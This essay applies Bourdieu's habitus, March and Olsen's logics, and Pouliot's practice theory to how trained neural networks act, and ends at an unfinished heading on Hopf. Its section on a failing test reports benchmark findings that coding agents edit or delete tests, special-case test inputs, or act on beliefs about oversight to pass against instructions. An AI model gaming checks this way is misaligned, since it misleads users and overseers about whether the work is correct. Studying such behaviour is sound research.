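# Habitus and the logic of practice as a model of how trained neural networks act

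## Two standard models of action, and how a network is trained to act

A model of action is a general account of how someone comes to do one thing rather than another. Social scientists mostly work with two. In one, people calculate which option would have the best consequences and choose it. In the other, people work out what norms require of someone in their position and do it. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, and later the political scientists Vincent Pouliot and Ted Hopf, described a third model, in which most action comes from dispositions formed by past practice, with little calculation or consulting of norms.

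Bourdieu, Pouliot and Hopf were writing about people, but artificial neural networks now act too, in the sense that they run commands, edit files and send messages. Because they learn how to act through training, the third model seems a natural description of them. People also describe them as maximizers of reward or as followers of instructions, and each description has some merit. Comparing these descriptions requires some background on the two standard models and on what training does to a network.

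### Calculating consequences

The two standard models are usually called the "logic of expected consequences" and the "logic of appropriateness", names that come from the organisation theorist James March and the political scientist Johan Olsen. *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen 1998) contrasts the two logics in a discussion of states and treaties, but defines both for any individual actor.

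Under the logic of consequences, an actor chooses among alternatives by what will probably come of them. March (2009), in *Primer on Decision Making*, splits the procedure into four questions: which actions are possible; what might follow from each, and how likely that is; how much the decision maker values those results; and by what rule to choose, given the answers. The conventional rule is to take the action with the highest expected value, the one that would do best on average if the same choice came up many times. In symbols:

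$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a, s)\, U(o)$$

Here $A$ is the set of available actions, $s$ is the situation, $P(o \mid a, s)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of the outcome, a number that measures how much the actor values it. The sum is the expected utility of one action, and the chosen action $a^*$ is the one with the largest expected utility.

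March uses "rational" to describe a procedure, whether or not it leads to good results. A network whose actions score well has therefore not necessarily gone through the four questions; it may have chosen its actions some other way. March also thinks that virtually no person or organisation carries out the pure version of the procedure. Real decision makers look at a few options, often one after another, ignore many of the consequences, and stop at something good enough. He counts this "limited rationality" as a modification of the rational framework, so a network that weighed only two options and took the first tolerable one would still be a consequentialist.

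In this model, we explain an action by finding the results the actor expected from it, and we influence the action by changing the incentives.

### Matching conduct to norms

The logic of appropriateness starts from other questions. Managing Research Library's *decision making as rule following*, a short lexicon entry on March's account, lists three: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do in such a situation? Neither preferences, as people normally conceive them, nor expectations of the future enter directly. One can write this model as a mapping from a role and a situation to an "ought":

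$$N(r, s) = \{\, a \in A : \text{someone in role } r \text{ ought to do } a \text{ in } s \,\}$$

The actor then does something from the set $N(r, s)$. The formula contains no probabilities or utilities. Outcomes matter only when they change what kind of situation the actor is in. For example, a nurse who sees that a patient has stopped breathing is now in an emergency, and other duties apply.

Olsen and March (2004), in *The logic of appropriateness*, hold that people follow such rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate. The "ought" distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving regularly. A river that always runs through the same valley is regular, but it isn't following a norm in this sense. So explaining an action by appropriateness means finding the identity the situation called up and the meaning the actor gave to the situation, and influencing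 the action means offering a different reading of either.

March and Olsen themselves don't sharply separate rule-following from habit. According to the lexicon entry, people may ask themselves the three questions implicitly. *Elaborating the “New Institutionalism”* (March and Olsen 2005) reports that a central theme of organisation theory is that identification and habituation are fundamental mechanisms in shaping behaviour. They would probably count a clerk who stamps forms in the prescribed order without thinking as a rule-follower.

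Nor do they take the two logics to exclude each other. March and Olsen describe four ways to relate them:

- The clearer logic wins. Where preferences and consequences are precise but identities are vague, people calculate; where roles are clear and consequences murky, they go by the role.
- One logic settles the large decision and the other refines it. Either logic can take either part.
- Calculation gives way to rules over time. People enter a new relationship for what they can get out of it, build up rules and identities as they gain experience, and pass these on to whoever comes next.
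- Each logic is a special case of the other. A convinced consequentialist sees rules as devices for saving the cost of bargaining afresh, and a convinced institutionalist sees calculation as one more rule, suited to certain roles.

If every action can be redescribed to fit either logic, no single action can tell them apart. March and Olsen still keep the two logics separate because they lead to different explanations and different accounts of how institutions change. We can distinguish them in networks the same way, by looking at what would make the behaviour change.

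### A third possibility

Both logics put a representation in the actor's head before the act, either a picture of the future or a rule for the occasion. Pouliot (2008), in *The Logic of Practicality*, calls this a representational bias, because theorists attend to what agents think about and neglect what they think from. He argues that many practices come from inarticulate know-how, which makes one course of action self-evident. A fluent English speaker says "big red bus" without weighing the effects of "red big bus", and most speakers could not state the rule. In the dispositional model, much ordinary conduct works this way. Past practice leaves lasting, largely tacit dispositions, and the situation triggers them. Bourdieu calls the whole system of these dispositions "habitus".

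### What training does to a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It multiplies its input numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over many layers to produce output numbers. In a language model, the input represents a stretch of text, and the output gives a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. The weights, typically billions of them, start out random, and an automatic process called training changes them.

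The standard method of changing the weights is gradient descent. Engineers choose a measure of error, the loss, which is high when the network gives a low probability to the text that actually came next. For each weight, a computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. These slopes make up the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with a fresh batch of examples. Training accumulates a very large number of these small adjustments, and no step stores a rule or a goal as such.

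Language models are usually trained in several stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, which includes program code and programmers' arguments about it. A pretrained network can continue almost any text roughly as someone who writes that kind of text would. Fine-tuning then trains the network in much the same way on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant gives good answers.

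Reinforcement learning trains the network on its own actions instead of example text. Something outside the network gives these actions a score, called the reward, and the update makes the actions that scored well more probable and those that scored badly less so. Programming suits this method because programmers already write unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check its output against the right answer. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) gives the availability of such tests as the main reason reinforcement learning is popular in code generation, and adds that badly safeguarded tests can be gamed. The word "reward" can mislead, because in the basic procedure it refers to a number that the training program uses to decide how to change the weights, and the network need not represent that number or want it.

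What comes out of all this is a policy, a function that gives the probability of each action in each situation:

$$\pi(a \mid s), \qquad \sum_{a \in A} \pi(a \mid s) = 1$$

For a coding agent (a language model inside a program that runs the commands it writes and returns the results), the situation is everything in the current input: the instructions, the files it has opened, the last error message. The action is the next command. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), which models people as if each had a language model in the brain, uses "action" in nearly the same way, for the last step, when a network turns an assembled prompt into an action. The paper also distinguishes patterns of behaviour in the weights, which change slowly through repeated exposure, from patterns in the prompt, which affects behaviour for the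 moment without changing the weights. An instruction such as "do not edit the tests" is in the prompt, but how much difference it makes depends on the weights.

Having a policy is compatible with all three models of action. A perfect maximizer's policy puts all its probability on $a^*$, while a perfect norm-follower's spreads it over $N(r, s)$. Any network with fixed weights also trivially acts from trained dispositions, since its weights and situation together fix the probabilities. To be of interest, the dispositional model must imply something about how $\pi$ shifts, or fails to shift, when the situation changes.

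### The failing test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that checks whether a number is prime. The agent writes the function and runs the tests, and one test fails. The agent can then fix the function, or it can change the test so that everything passes even though the function is still wrong.

This does happen, though how often varies widely with the set-up. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, for instance by requiring that 7 not be prime. They told the agents to put the specification first and not to touch the tests, so an agent could pass only by breaking these instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of realistic tasks spread over several files, but only 2.9% of a matching set of short algorithmic puzzles. Agents cheated in several ways, including altering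 the tests and writing code that recognised a test and returned the result needed to pass it.

Results are less alarming when the tests are sound. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 145 programming problems with clear answers and full access to the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code never altered the files, and Google's Gemini CLI modified them in a single run. All these agents are at least a year old. Among newer ones, Gemini 4 Neon, from November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios of ordinary work, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tasks differ too much for these results to show a trend.

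A maximizing model explains the altered test by the results the agent expected from each action. Suppose a pass is worth 1 to the agent however it is achieved, a repair succeeds with probability 0.6, and an edit to the test succeeds with probability 0.95. The agent then edits the test. If it also expects a reviewer to catch one edit in ten, with a penalty of 5, the expected utility of editing drops to 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and the same agent repairs the function. The numbers are invented, but they show that a change in the agent's expectations alone can reverse its choice.

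Norm-matching explains the agent's behavior by how it interprets its role and situation. The agent may see itself as a maintainer whose job is to get the tests passing, or it may see the test as outdated and correct it, as a conscientious programmer would. This is plausible for the contradictory tests of Zhong and colleagues, and Gabor and colleagues remark that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even against instructions. The explanation is weaker when the test is sound and the user has forbidden edits, because one then has to suppose that the agent followed a competing norm or badly misread the situation.

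The dispositional explanation doesn't require the agent to have expected anything or judged anything appropriate. During training, the agent repeatedly encountered failing tests, some edits made them pass, and the updates made edits of that kind more probable. *SpecBench* (2026) notes that when the only feedback is whether the tests pass, an agent can take the easiest route to passing them. When the trained agent later encounters a failing test, it makes the kind of edit that training made more probable.

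Gemini is a clearer case, because in 3.4% of the 145 problems it deleted the test script after its solution had already passed. The deletion did not improve its score, so it is hard to explain as score maximization. Gabor and colleagues attribute it to training in which Gemini learned to clean up test files it had created, a habit it then applied to files it had not created. They infer this from the behaviour, though, and a defender of norm-matching could reply that Gemini misapplied a good norm, "clear away your scratch files".

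Changing the instructions gives mixed results as well. When Zhong and colleagues replaced loose wording with strict wording that told the agent to stop and report a flawed test, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory versions of the short puzzles fell from 92% to 1%. On the larger tasks, a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%. The loose prompts already forbade changes to the tests. With the same weights, the stated rule therefore controlled behaviour almost completely on the puzzles but rather weakly on the larger tasks. Expected outcomes also seem to affect behaviour. A 2026 forum post, *why do models task game*, traces some of this behaviour in the Chinese language model DeepSeek v4 Pro to its beliefs about oversight, which rules out a crude reflex as the full explanation in that case.

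The table gives each model in its pure form, with the failing test as the case in point.

| Model of action | Outcomes change (a reviewer now catches edits) | Stated rules change (the user forbids edits) | Unfamiliar situation (a new kind of check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximization | Behaviour changes as soon as the agent learns of it, with no new training | Behaviour changes only if breaking the rule has a cost | The agent works out the likely results afresh and acts as well as its forecasts allow |
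| Norm-matching | No change, unless the reviewer alters what the role requires | Behaviour changes at once, penalty or no penalty | The agent looks for the nearest role and rule, and wavers if none fits |
| Dispositional | The old response continues until further training alters it | Little change, unless training has tied the response to such rules | The old response appears where the cues resemble those of training, even if it no longer makes sense |

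## Bourdieu's habitus, field and practical sense

Bourdieu's account of action is more flexible than the pure dispositional model, in which a given cue always produces the same response. He developed it largely from fieldwork among the Kabyle, a Berber people in the mountains of northern Algeria. He wanted to explain why their dealings with one another were orderly even though nobody seemed to be consulting rules, and shrewd even though nobody seemed to be calculating.

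### The definition of habitus

Bourdieu defined habitus many times, with slightly different wording each time. *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1972; English translation 1977) gives one of the more compact definitions, in which a habitus is "a system of lasting, transposable dispositions" that integrates past experiences and functions at every moment as "a matrix of perceptions, appreciations, and actions".

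A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way, whether or not the response ever occurs. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The dispositions Bourdieu describes belong to people and form systems, so a person's table manners, way of walking and sense of what counts as showing off tend to be consistent with one another.

These dispositions are lasting because they outlive the occasions that produced them. Someone who moves from Glasgow to London at thirty will probably still have a Glasgow accent at sixty. Bourdieu thought the earliest dispositions were the hardest to shift, since people perceive and judge all their later experience through them. He used the term hysteresis for dispositions that survive the conditions that formed them. Dispositions are also transposable, because what a person picks up in one kind of task carries over to others. A person's handwriting,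 for example, stays recognisable on paper and on a blackboard, although pen and chalk require quite different movements.

The clause about past experiences rules out instinct and any decision to become a certain sort of person. People act on these experiences without having to remember them. An adult who holds a fork properly can't recall the corrections that taught her to do it. Much of this learning happens at home, where a child experiences the family's economic position as a way of living, through what people waste, what they repair, and what they dismiss as "not for the likes of us".

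The most ambitious claim is that the habitus is a "matrix", which produces actions and also the perceptions and judgements that come before them. Bourdieu (1998), in *Practical Reason*, takes an example from the Duke of Saint-Simon, whose memoirs of the court of Louis XIV record quarrels over who should bow first. These quarrels look ridiculous to anyone without a courtier's habitus, but a courtier perceives a late bow as an insult and answers it. The maximizing model takes the situation and the available actions as given. On Bourdieu's theory, the habitus has already settled what the situation is and which responses come to mind before the agent compares any options, so it accounts for much of what the agent does.

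In theory, a fixed habitus should produce new conduct in a recognisable style, rather than a set response to each situation. Bourdieu called the habitus a generative principle of "regulated improvisations" and likened it to Noam Chomsky's generative grammar, which lets a speaker produce sentences nobody has said before. *La subjetivación de la fuerza objetiva* (Alexander, 2001) reports both descriptions but criticises Bourdieu for not meaning them.

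### Field, capital and the formula

Dispositions need an arena to operate in, which Bourdieu calls a field. A field has unequal positions, stakes that people compete for, and its own basic law. The law of the economic field is "business is business." The artistic field took shape in the nineteenth century by reversing that law, so that commercial motives came to disqualify an artist.

People use capital to compete, largely for more capital. Economic capital is money and property, and social capital is useful connections. Cultural capital is the knowledge, taste and qualifications that a field rewards, and *Distinction* (Bourdieu, 1984) gives survey figures on how much of it people inherit. Among French respondents with at most a primary or vocational certificate, 25% of those from upper-class families said they knew at least twelve of the musical works on a list, compared with 1.5% of those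 from working-class families. Their schooling was roughly the same, so most of the gap presumably comes from home. Any of these forms of capital becomes symbolic capital once other people have learned to perceive it as worthy of respect. Louis XIV's rank could make people bow because his courtiers had learned to notice and care about tiny differences of etiquette and dress.

Bourdieu calls caring about the stakes *illusio*, which means taking the game seriously and believing it worth the effort. He connects the word with the Latin *ludus* (game), though he admits the etymology is false. He illustrates illusio with a carving in Auch cathedral of two monks fighting over a prior's staff, which is worth nothing to anyone outside the monastery. Rebels have illusio too, since nobody tries to overthrow the ruling school of painting unless painting matters to them.

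Doxa is the part of the social world that goes without saying, and it underlies people's disagreements. It arises when the categories people think with match the divisions in their social world, so that this world seems obvious to them. Bourdieu describes doxa as deeper than ordinary belief because the people who hold it don't recognize it as a belief. People who hold an orthodoxy, by contrast, know that others reject it.

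*Distinction* condenses all this into a formula:

$$[(\text{habitus})(\text{capital})] + \text{field} = \text{practice}$$

It isn't arithmetic. Nobody has units for habitus, and a practice is not a sum. The juxtaposed brackets suggest that dispositions and resources work through each other (a taste for collecting paintings does little without money), and the plus sign that the result still depends on where a person is playing. One loses nothing by writing it as a function:

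$$\text{practice} = f(\text{habitus}, \text{capital}, \text{field})$$

The formula is mostly useful as a reminder that habitus can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The same habitus can lead to quite different conduct in another field, and two people may do the same thing for different reasons. The formula is also very hard to refute, because one can explain any surprising act by adjusting the unmeasured term, unless habitus is measured independently. For a network, the weights could stand in for habitus, and its tools and permissions for capital. It is less clear what would count as a field, since a field requires competitors who care about the same stakes.

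### Rules, calculation and the finished pattern

Bourdieu contrasted this theory with two others, one that explains action as obedience to a rule and one that explains it as conscious calculation. These correspond fairly closely to the logic of appropriateness and the logic of consequences, respectively.

Bourdieu's fieldwork on marriage gives the best evidence against the idea that people act by following rules. Among the Algerian families he studied, the official norm was that a man should marry his father's brother's daughter. About 3% of marriages fitted this norm, rising to about 6% in marabout families, which were stricter. Full compliance was impossible because not every man has such a cousin, but 3% is still very low. An anthropologist who asked how marriage worked and recorded the norm as the answer would have been wrong about nearly every marriage. Even the marriages that fitted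 the norm could mislead an observer, because some men married the cousin only because they had found nobody else, and let the village think they had done it out of respect for custom.

Bourdieu argues against explaining action as calculation by pointing out that "end" can mean either a goal or merely a finish. A scholar at home in academic life can choose a discipline, a thesis director and a research topic because each seems interesting at the time. If these choices lead to election to the Collège de France, the country's most prestigious academic institution, a biographer who concludes that the scholar had been aiming for it all along mistakes the finish for a goal.

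According to Bourdieu, both errors have the same source. Scholars study the *opus operatum*, the finished work, and mistake it for the *modus operandi*, the way of working that produced it. *A Review of Pierre Bourdieu's Outline of a Theory of Practice* traces this mistake to the analyst's position as an outsider. Having no place in the play of social life, the analyst looks for a representation of it and then assumes an underlying code. Similarly, a stranger needs a map because he doesn't know the way, and the map shows him every route at once. The people who live there don't have this overall view, only a series of walks they know how to take. If the stranger concludes that they carry the map in their heads, he is attributing his own aid to them.

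In *Pascalian Meditations*, Bourdieu extends the diagnosis to scholarly life as a whole. Scholars are free from the urgencies of the world, so they tend to forget how urgency affects thinking. A marriage broker or a boxer has to act immediately on partial information. An analyst with plenty of time and the complete record will easily find reasons for the action that the broker or boxer had no time to form.

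Bourdieu's diagnosis doesn't prove that any particular person failed to calculate, and some scholars do plan their way to the Collège de France. But it does rule out inferring a plan or a rule from an orderly result, as people often do with networks. A coding agent's transcript that ends with every test passing is an opus operatum, a finished product. It looks like the pursuit of a passing score whether or not the agent ever represented the score.

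Bourdieu himself saw a link with artificial intelligence, but he had in mind expert systems, an older technology that applies an expert's knowledge as explicit rules. Engineers building these systems had found it laborious to extract that knowledge. Bourdieu remarks that a doctor making a diagnosis or a professor grading an exam uses a very complex system of classification but has never formulated it as a system, and that doing so takes a great deal of work. Trained networks largely avoid this work by learning from examples, which makes them much more like his doctor than expert systems were.

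### The timing of a gift

Gift exchange is Bourdieu's favourite example, and *Outline* opens with it. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss had argued in the 1920s that people are obliged to give gifts, to accept them and to give in return. Claude Lévi-Strauss then treated gift exchange as a cycle of reciprocity, in which gift and return gift are two halves of one exchange. Bourdieu objects that this model leaves out time, and with it most of what the participants are doing.

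If a neighbour brings a basket of figs and the household immediately hands over a basket of equal value, it has in effect refused the gift. Giving the same figs back a week later would be worse. But if a year passes with nothing in return, the neighbour will feel slighted and may have lost face. So the return gift has to be different and delayed, but not for too long. The right delay depends on the size of the gift, the families' standing with each other, and whether an upcoming wedding offers a natural occasion. The delay lets each side experience its gift as a free act of generosity, even though everyone would notice if the exchanges stopped.

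"Return what you receive" is a good rule, but it doesn't specify when the household should reciprocate. A schedule that everyone knew, such as thirty days for fruit and ninety for a lamb, would turn the return gift into an instalment on a debt. The more exactly the rule specified the practice, the less the practice would be gift-giving. Open calculation would also ruin it, since a neighbour who says he is bringing figs because he expects a favour in the spring is offering a loan.

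The household instead has practical sense, which Bourdieu usually explains through ball games. A good tennis player runs to where the ball is going to be. She hits to the left because her opponent is already running to the right, without first comparing the likely results of hitting left and right. Bourdieu borrows the philosopher Edmund Husserl's distinction between a project, which treats the future as a possibility that may or may not come about, and protension, an anticipation that is part of perceiving the present. For example, when we see a cube, we take it to have a back that we can't see. In the same way, the opening on the left is part of what the player sees. Practical sense therefore involves anticipation, so a test that showed only some sensitivity to the future would not count against it.

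I would not follow Bourdieu all the way, a sceptic might say: perhaps the tennis player computes the options too fast to notice.

The player's experience of the rally can't show whether she is computing quickly or perceiving through training, since the two might feel the same. The gift example has a similar gap. Bourdieu has shown that nobody can calculate openly and still be giving a gift, but this doesn't rule out secret calculation.

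### Maximization under another name?

Suppose that returning a gift after $t$ days earns the household honour $H(t)$, which is negative on the first day, highest after about a month, and negative again after a year. A secret calculator chooses

$$t^* = \arg\max_t H(t)$$

and arrives with a present after a month. Bourdieu's man of honour, who has never given it a thought, arrives after a month as well. Bourdieu calls what he does a "strategy" that brings in symbolic "profit". Critics have asked, reasonably enough, what distinguishes this from the economics Bourdieu says he rejects.

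In his introduction to Bulletin du MAUSS's *Au coeur des Sciences Sociales* (1987), the sociologist Alain Caillé says that an economic way of thinking spoils Bourdieu's sociology. He argues, about rational models of action in general, that anyone who has people maximizing an advantage of any kind can't claim to have left utilitarianism behind. This objection applies whether the advantage is money or honour.

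Jon Elster, a philosopher of social science who reviewed *La Distinction* when it appeared, has a different complaint. He writes that a goal without a subject for whom it is a goal is an incoherent notion. He is criticizing Michel Foucault's account, in which prisons serve domination without anyone having planned it, and he then accuses Bourdieu of arguing in a similar way about schools and inequality. Elster insists that pointing out something's useful effects doesn't explain it unless one can also show how those effects keep it going.

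Alexander makes nearly the opposite criticism, calling the habitus a Trojan horse for determinism. He argues that Bourdieu promises creativity but describes an actor who copies the surrounding social structure and then reproduces it. In his reading, even friendship and love become strategies for finding people with a similar habitus. This criticism and the charge of disguised maximization can both be true, because maximization here concerns the results of behaviour, while determinism concerns the process behind it. For example, a chess program that looks up its moves in a table of solved endgames plays perfectly without any freedom.

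In *Practical Reason*, Bourdieu answers the charge of utilitarianism by rejecting two reductions he takes it to involve. The first reduces action to conscious calculation, whereas he holds that people with a feel for the game seldom think of their ends as ends. The second reduces all ends to economic ones, whereas he argues that each field creates its own interest, which may look like folly to people in another field. He says he used the word "interest" to break with a flattering picture of intellectuals as disinterested, and concedes that he would now prefer "illusio" or "investment".

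The first half of the reply seems to me to describe the theory correctly, and it answers much of Elster's objection.

Training supplies the missing link from effect back to cause. Bourdieu retells a story about a duke who gives his son a purse full of crowns. Six months later the boy proudly reports that he hasn't spent any, and the duke throws the purse out of the window. Lessons like this, along with many less dramatic ones, make generous acts more likely, and Bourdieu adds that such dispositions last only where the surroundings keep rewarding them. Generosity brings honour, which strengthens the disposition to be generous without anyone having to aim at honour. Reinforcement learning has the same structure. However, this doesn't answer Elster's larger objection. To explain a whole school system by its contribution to inequality, Bourdieu would need a feedback loop that acts on institutions,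 which lessons in generosity don't provide.

Against Caillé the reply is weaker. Part of his charge is too easy to make, since anything with dispositions maximizes something. Let $d(s)$ be the act that a disposition produces in situation $s$, and define a utility that counts the act itself as the outcome:

$$U(a, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = d(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By this definition, anyone who acts on the disposition maximizes $U$ perfectly, and so does a glass that breaks when someone drops it. A maximizing theory is informative only if it specifies the advantage beforehand. This objection also applies to Bourdieu, because his concept of symbolic profit is nearly as flexible. Under it, the boy who saves the crowns is accumulating capital, and so the duke who throws them away can be described as investing it. If every field has its own interest and every sacrifice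 can count as an investment, it is hard to think of an act that would count as a loss.

The theory would be better if it used profit only to explain how dispositions form, not to explain single acts. It would then differ from maximization in a way that could be tested. If giving gifts stopped bringing honour overnight, a man who calculated would stop giving as soon as he heard, while a man of honour would go on for a while. Bourdieu comes close to this position when he discusses La Rochefoucauld, the seventeenth-century moralist who saw calculation behind every noble gesture. Bourdieu says this reading is wrong about societies where honour is intact but becomes right as money spreads and people learn to calculate. He therefore allows that calculation sometimes explains what people do. His own marriage data include an example, the man who marries his cousin for want of anyone better and knowingly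 passes it off as piety.

Alexander is right that Bourdieu says little about how people come to question the rules they grew up with, and that Bourdieu tends to trace revolt to outside causes. For example, Bourdieu explains the student revolt of May 1968 largely by a surplus of graduates for the available posts. Mead, who defends an anti-mechanistic reading of Bourdieu, grants that mechanistic traces remain. But Alexander is too quick to infer that determined behaviour must be rigid. A fixed grammar can produce an unlimited number of sentences, and a network with frozen weights can write a program that nobody has written before.

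## Pouliot's logic of practicality and Hopf's logic of habit

Vincent Pouliot and Ted Hopf also disagree mainly about whether dispositions can improvise or only repeat. Both study international relations, where most explanations of what governments do refer to interests or norms, and both wanted to explain things officials do without deliberating. Pouliot works from Bourdieu's habitus. Hopf's idea is closer to habit in the everyday sense, which makes it simpler and easier to prove wrong.

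### What diplomats think from

Pouliot published his argument in 2008, and it later came out in French as *La logique du praticable* (Pouliot 2017). Besides the logics of consequences and appropriateness, he criticises the logic of arguing, which the political scientist Thomas Risse developed from the philosophy of Jürgen Habermas. People who follow this third logic discuss what is true and which norms they can justify, then act on the better argument. Governments drawing up a new law of the sea might do this.

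Pouliot's charge of representational bias also applies to the logic of arguing, since a minister who argues has reasons in mind. He grants that the three logics explain a good deal of politics, but he thinks they leave out the know-how that makes a few options look sensible and keeps others from coming to mind.

Pouliot takes diplomacy as his example. Scholars tend to describe it as a strategic weighing of costs and benefits, but experienced diplomats describe it differently. Harold Nicolson thought its essence was common sense, and Ernest Satow, in his guide to the profession, defined it by intelligence and tact. These descriptions are weak evidence on their own, since people in most professions like to think that outsiders couldn't reduce their skill to a method.

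Pouliot gets a better argument from Henry Kissinger, who had been a professor and US secretary of state. Kissinger wrote that an analyst picks his problem, takes as long as he needs and has all the facts, while a statesman has his problems forced on him, is short of time, and must act on assessments he can't yet verify. Bourdieu made the same point about boxers and marriage brokers.

The charge is harder to support against the logic of appropriateness, because March and Olsen allowed for rules that people follow without thinking. Pouliot replies that most constructivists, the scholars who explain world politics by shared norms and identities, have used the idea to describe people who conform deliberately, because it benefits them, because someone persuaded them, or because they want to feel justified. A few accept that conformity can become automatic, but they still describe it as starting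 with a conscious rule. Jeffrey Checkel, for instance, describes people who first comply with a norm out of calculation and end up taking it for granted.

Pouliot thinks that much know-how never goes through a conscious phase. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a child learns chess by watching other people's moves and noticing which of his own they allow. The child can learn to play correctly without being able to state any of the rules. Pouliot argues that heads of state, few of whom have studied international law, learn the rules of sovereignty in much the same way. He relies on the psychologist Arthur Reber's experiments for evidence that people can learn complex patterns like this.

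### Two kinds of knowledge

Pouliot sums up the contrast in a table of two ideal types, which are deliberately simplified descriptions that real cases only approximate. The labels "knowing that" and "knowing how" come from Ryle.

| | Reflective knowledge (knowing that) | Practical knowledge (knowing how) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive status | Conscious and intentional; its holder can state it | Tacit, inarticulate, automatic |
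| Mode of learning | Through formal schemes, with reflection | Through experience, by doing, mostly unspoken |
| Relation to practice | Behind the practice: it comes before the act | Inside the practice: it exists in the doing |
| Inference | Explicit and open to justification | Implicit and self-evident |
| Direction of fit | Mind to world (observing) | World to mind (doing) |
| Form of reasoning | "In situation X, one should do Y", for instrumental or normative reasons | "In situation X, Y follows" |

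The philosopher John Searle illustrates "direction of fit" with a man who goes round a shop with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down whatever he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical, but if there is a mismatch, the shopper changes what is in the basket, while the detective changes his list. Pouliot compares practical knowledge to the shopper, who makes the world match what he has in mind, and reflective knowledge to the detective.

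The direction-of-fit row doesn't match the others well. A shopping list is an explicit written representation, yet it has the direction of fit that Pouliot assigns to tacit know-how, as does any calculated plan. Direction of fit separates acting from observing, but it can't show that an action came from practical sense. The same limit applies to networks. Pretraining adjusts the weights to match existing text, as the detective adjusts his list to match the basket, while a coding agent changes files, as the shopper changes his basket to match his list. This difference doesn't show whether the agent contains an explicit representation like the shopping list.

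Pouliot uses habitus to explain where practical knowledge comes from, and picks out four features of it. As in Bourdieu, habitus is historical and mostly tacit, and Pouliot stresses that it is partly bodily, as in riding a bicycle or playing the flute. It is relational, since people form their dispositions in dealings with others. It is also dispositional, so it inclines people towards some acts without fixing which one they will perform. Pouliot compares it to customary law, where a few general schemes produce a limited range of possible answers.

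A language model's policy easily counts as historical, because it comes from past training, and as dispositional, because it consists of probabilities. It lacks the bodily feature, and the relational feature is doubtful, because the network learns from text that records people's dealings with one another but never had a place in those dealings.

### Peace as a practice

Pouliot tests the theory on peace between states. In the 1950s the political scientist Karl Deutsch introduced the term "security community" for a group of peoples with real assurance that they will settle their disputes without fighting. The usual constructivist explanation, from Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett, is that the members come to share an identity. Pouliot gives more weight to what their officials do. He argues that in a security community, diplomacy is the self-evident way to settle a dispute. Officials still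 calculate and disagree, but they choose among diplomatic moves and never ask whether diplomacy is the right approach.

Pouliot argues that explaining peace by peaceful behaviour is no more circular than saying that water consists of H₂O, which was a discovery about what water is made of. This answer works only if one can identify self-evident diplomacy separately from the peace it is supposed to make up. Rival states also negotiate, as the Americans and Soviets did throughout the Cold War, so one has to show that nobody considered using force, as well as that diplomacy took place.

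Pouliot's main illustration is the quarrel within NATO over the American and British invasion of Iraq. Many observers predicted the end of the alliance, and the commentator Robert Kagan wrote that Americans were from Mars and Europeans from Venus. Yet no member threatened another with violence, even in veiled terms, and by 2006 a French official at NATO could tell Pouliot that the tensions with the Americans had gone. He concludes that the security community was healthy.

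He would expect this outcome, but the standard models predict it too. A French government calculating its interests would be very unlikely to threaten the United States with war over Iraq, and one following norms would refrain because the two countries were allies.

Pouliot's *International Security in Practice* (2010) offers a better test, because its case could have come out either way. He carried out 69 interviews in Moscow, Brussels, Washington, Berlin, London and Ottawa about relations between NATO and Russia. He looked for three signs that diplomacy had become self-evident: the possibility of force had disappeared, disputes had become normal, and the two sides cooperated daily on the ground. He found that by 2006 diplomacy was normal but not self-evident, which shows that the concept can at least fail to fit a case.

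In *Roundtable Review of Vincent Pouliot. International Security in Practice* (Lu, Goldgeier and colleagues, 2011), the historian Peter Jackson raises a serious objection to the interviews, in which officials told Pouliot that war was out of the question. Jackson points out that diplomats learn to talk this way, partly because soldiers gain influence at their expense once anyone mentions force. In the French foreign ministry's records from the years before both world wars, he very rarely found an explicit reference to force, even in internal letters, although the prospect of war dominated the ministry both times. Pouliot replies that the officials' answers probably reflect both what they really thought and how diplomats learn to talk, since diplomats' preference for peaceful language is stronger at some times than at others.

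In the same roundtable, the political scientist Robert Jervis doubts that Pouliot had much tacit knowledge to find. He says diplomats are highly self-aware and nothing in the book would surprise them. Ole Jacob Sending adds that interviews and policy documents capture what people can put into words, so some of what Pouliot counts as inarticulate may be ordinary conscious belief. Pouliot concedes part of this, saying that practices are both reflective and inarticulate, and that he may have given the reflective side too little attention while bringing out the neglected inarticulate side.

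Some of the trouble comes from the word "practice". *Parsing the Practice Turn* (2015) finds that it covers three concepts: practice as a process, practical knowledge, and practices in a sense close to institutions. Diplomacy is certainly an institution, but that alone doesn't show that the people who keep it going act from practical knowledge, because officials can staff an institution for decades while thinking hard about every move.

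Later events are another reason not to read too much into the Iraq case. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then US president-elect, declined to rule out using military force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. Pouliot could answer that he studies career officials, who spend decades in one organisational culture, because political leaders come and go. That is a fair defence of the theory as an account of diplomats, but a weaker defence of it as a theory of peace, because political leaders decide whether to go to war.

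### Hopf's formula

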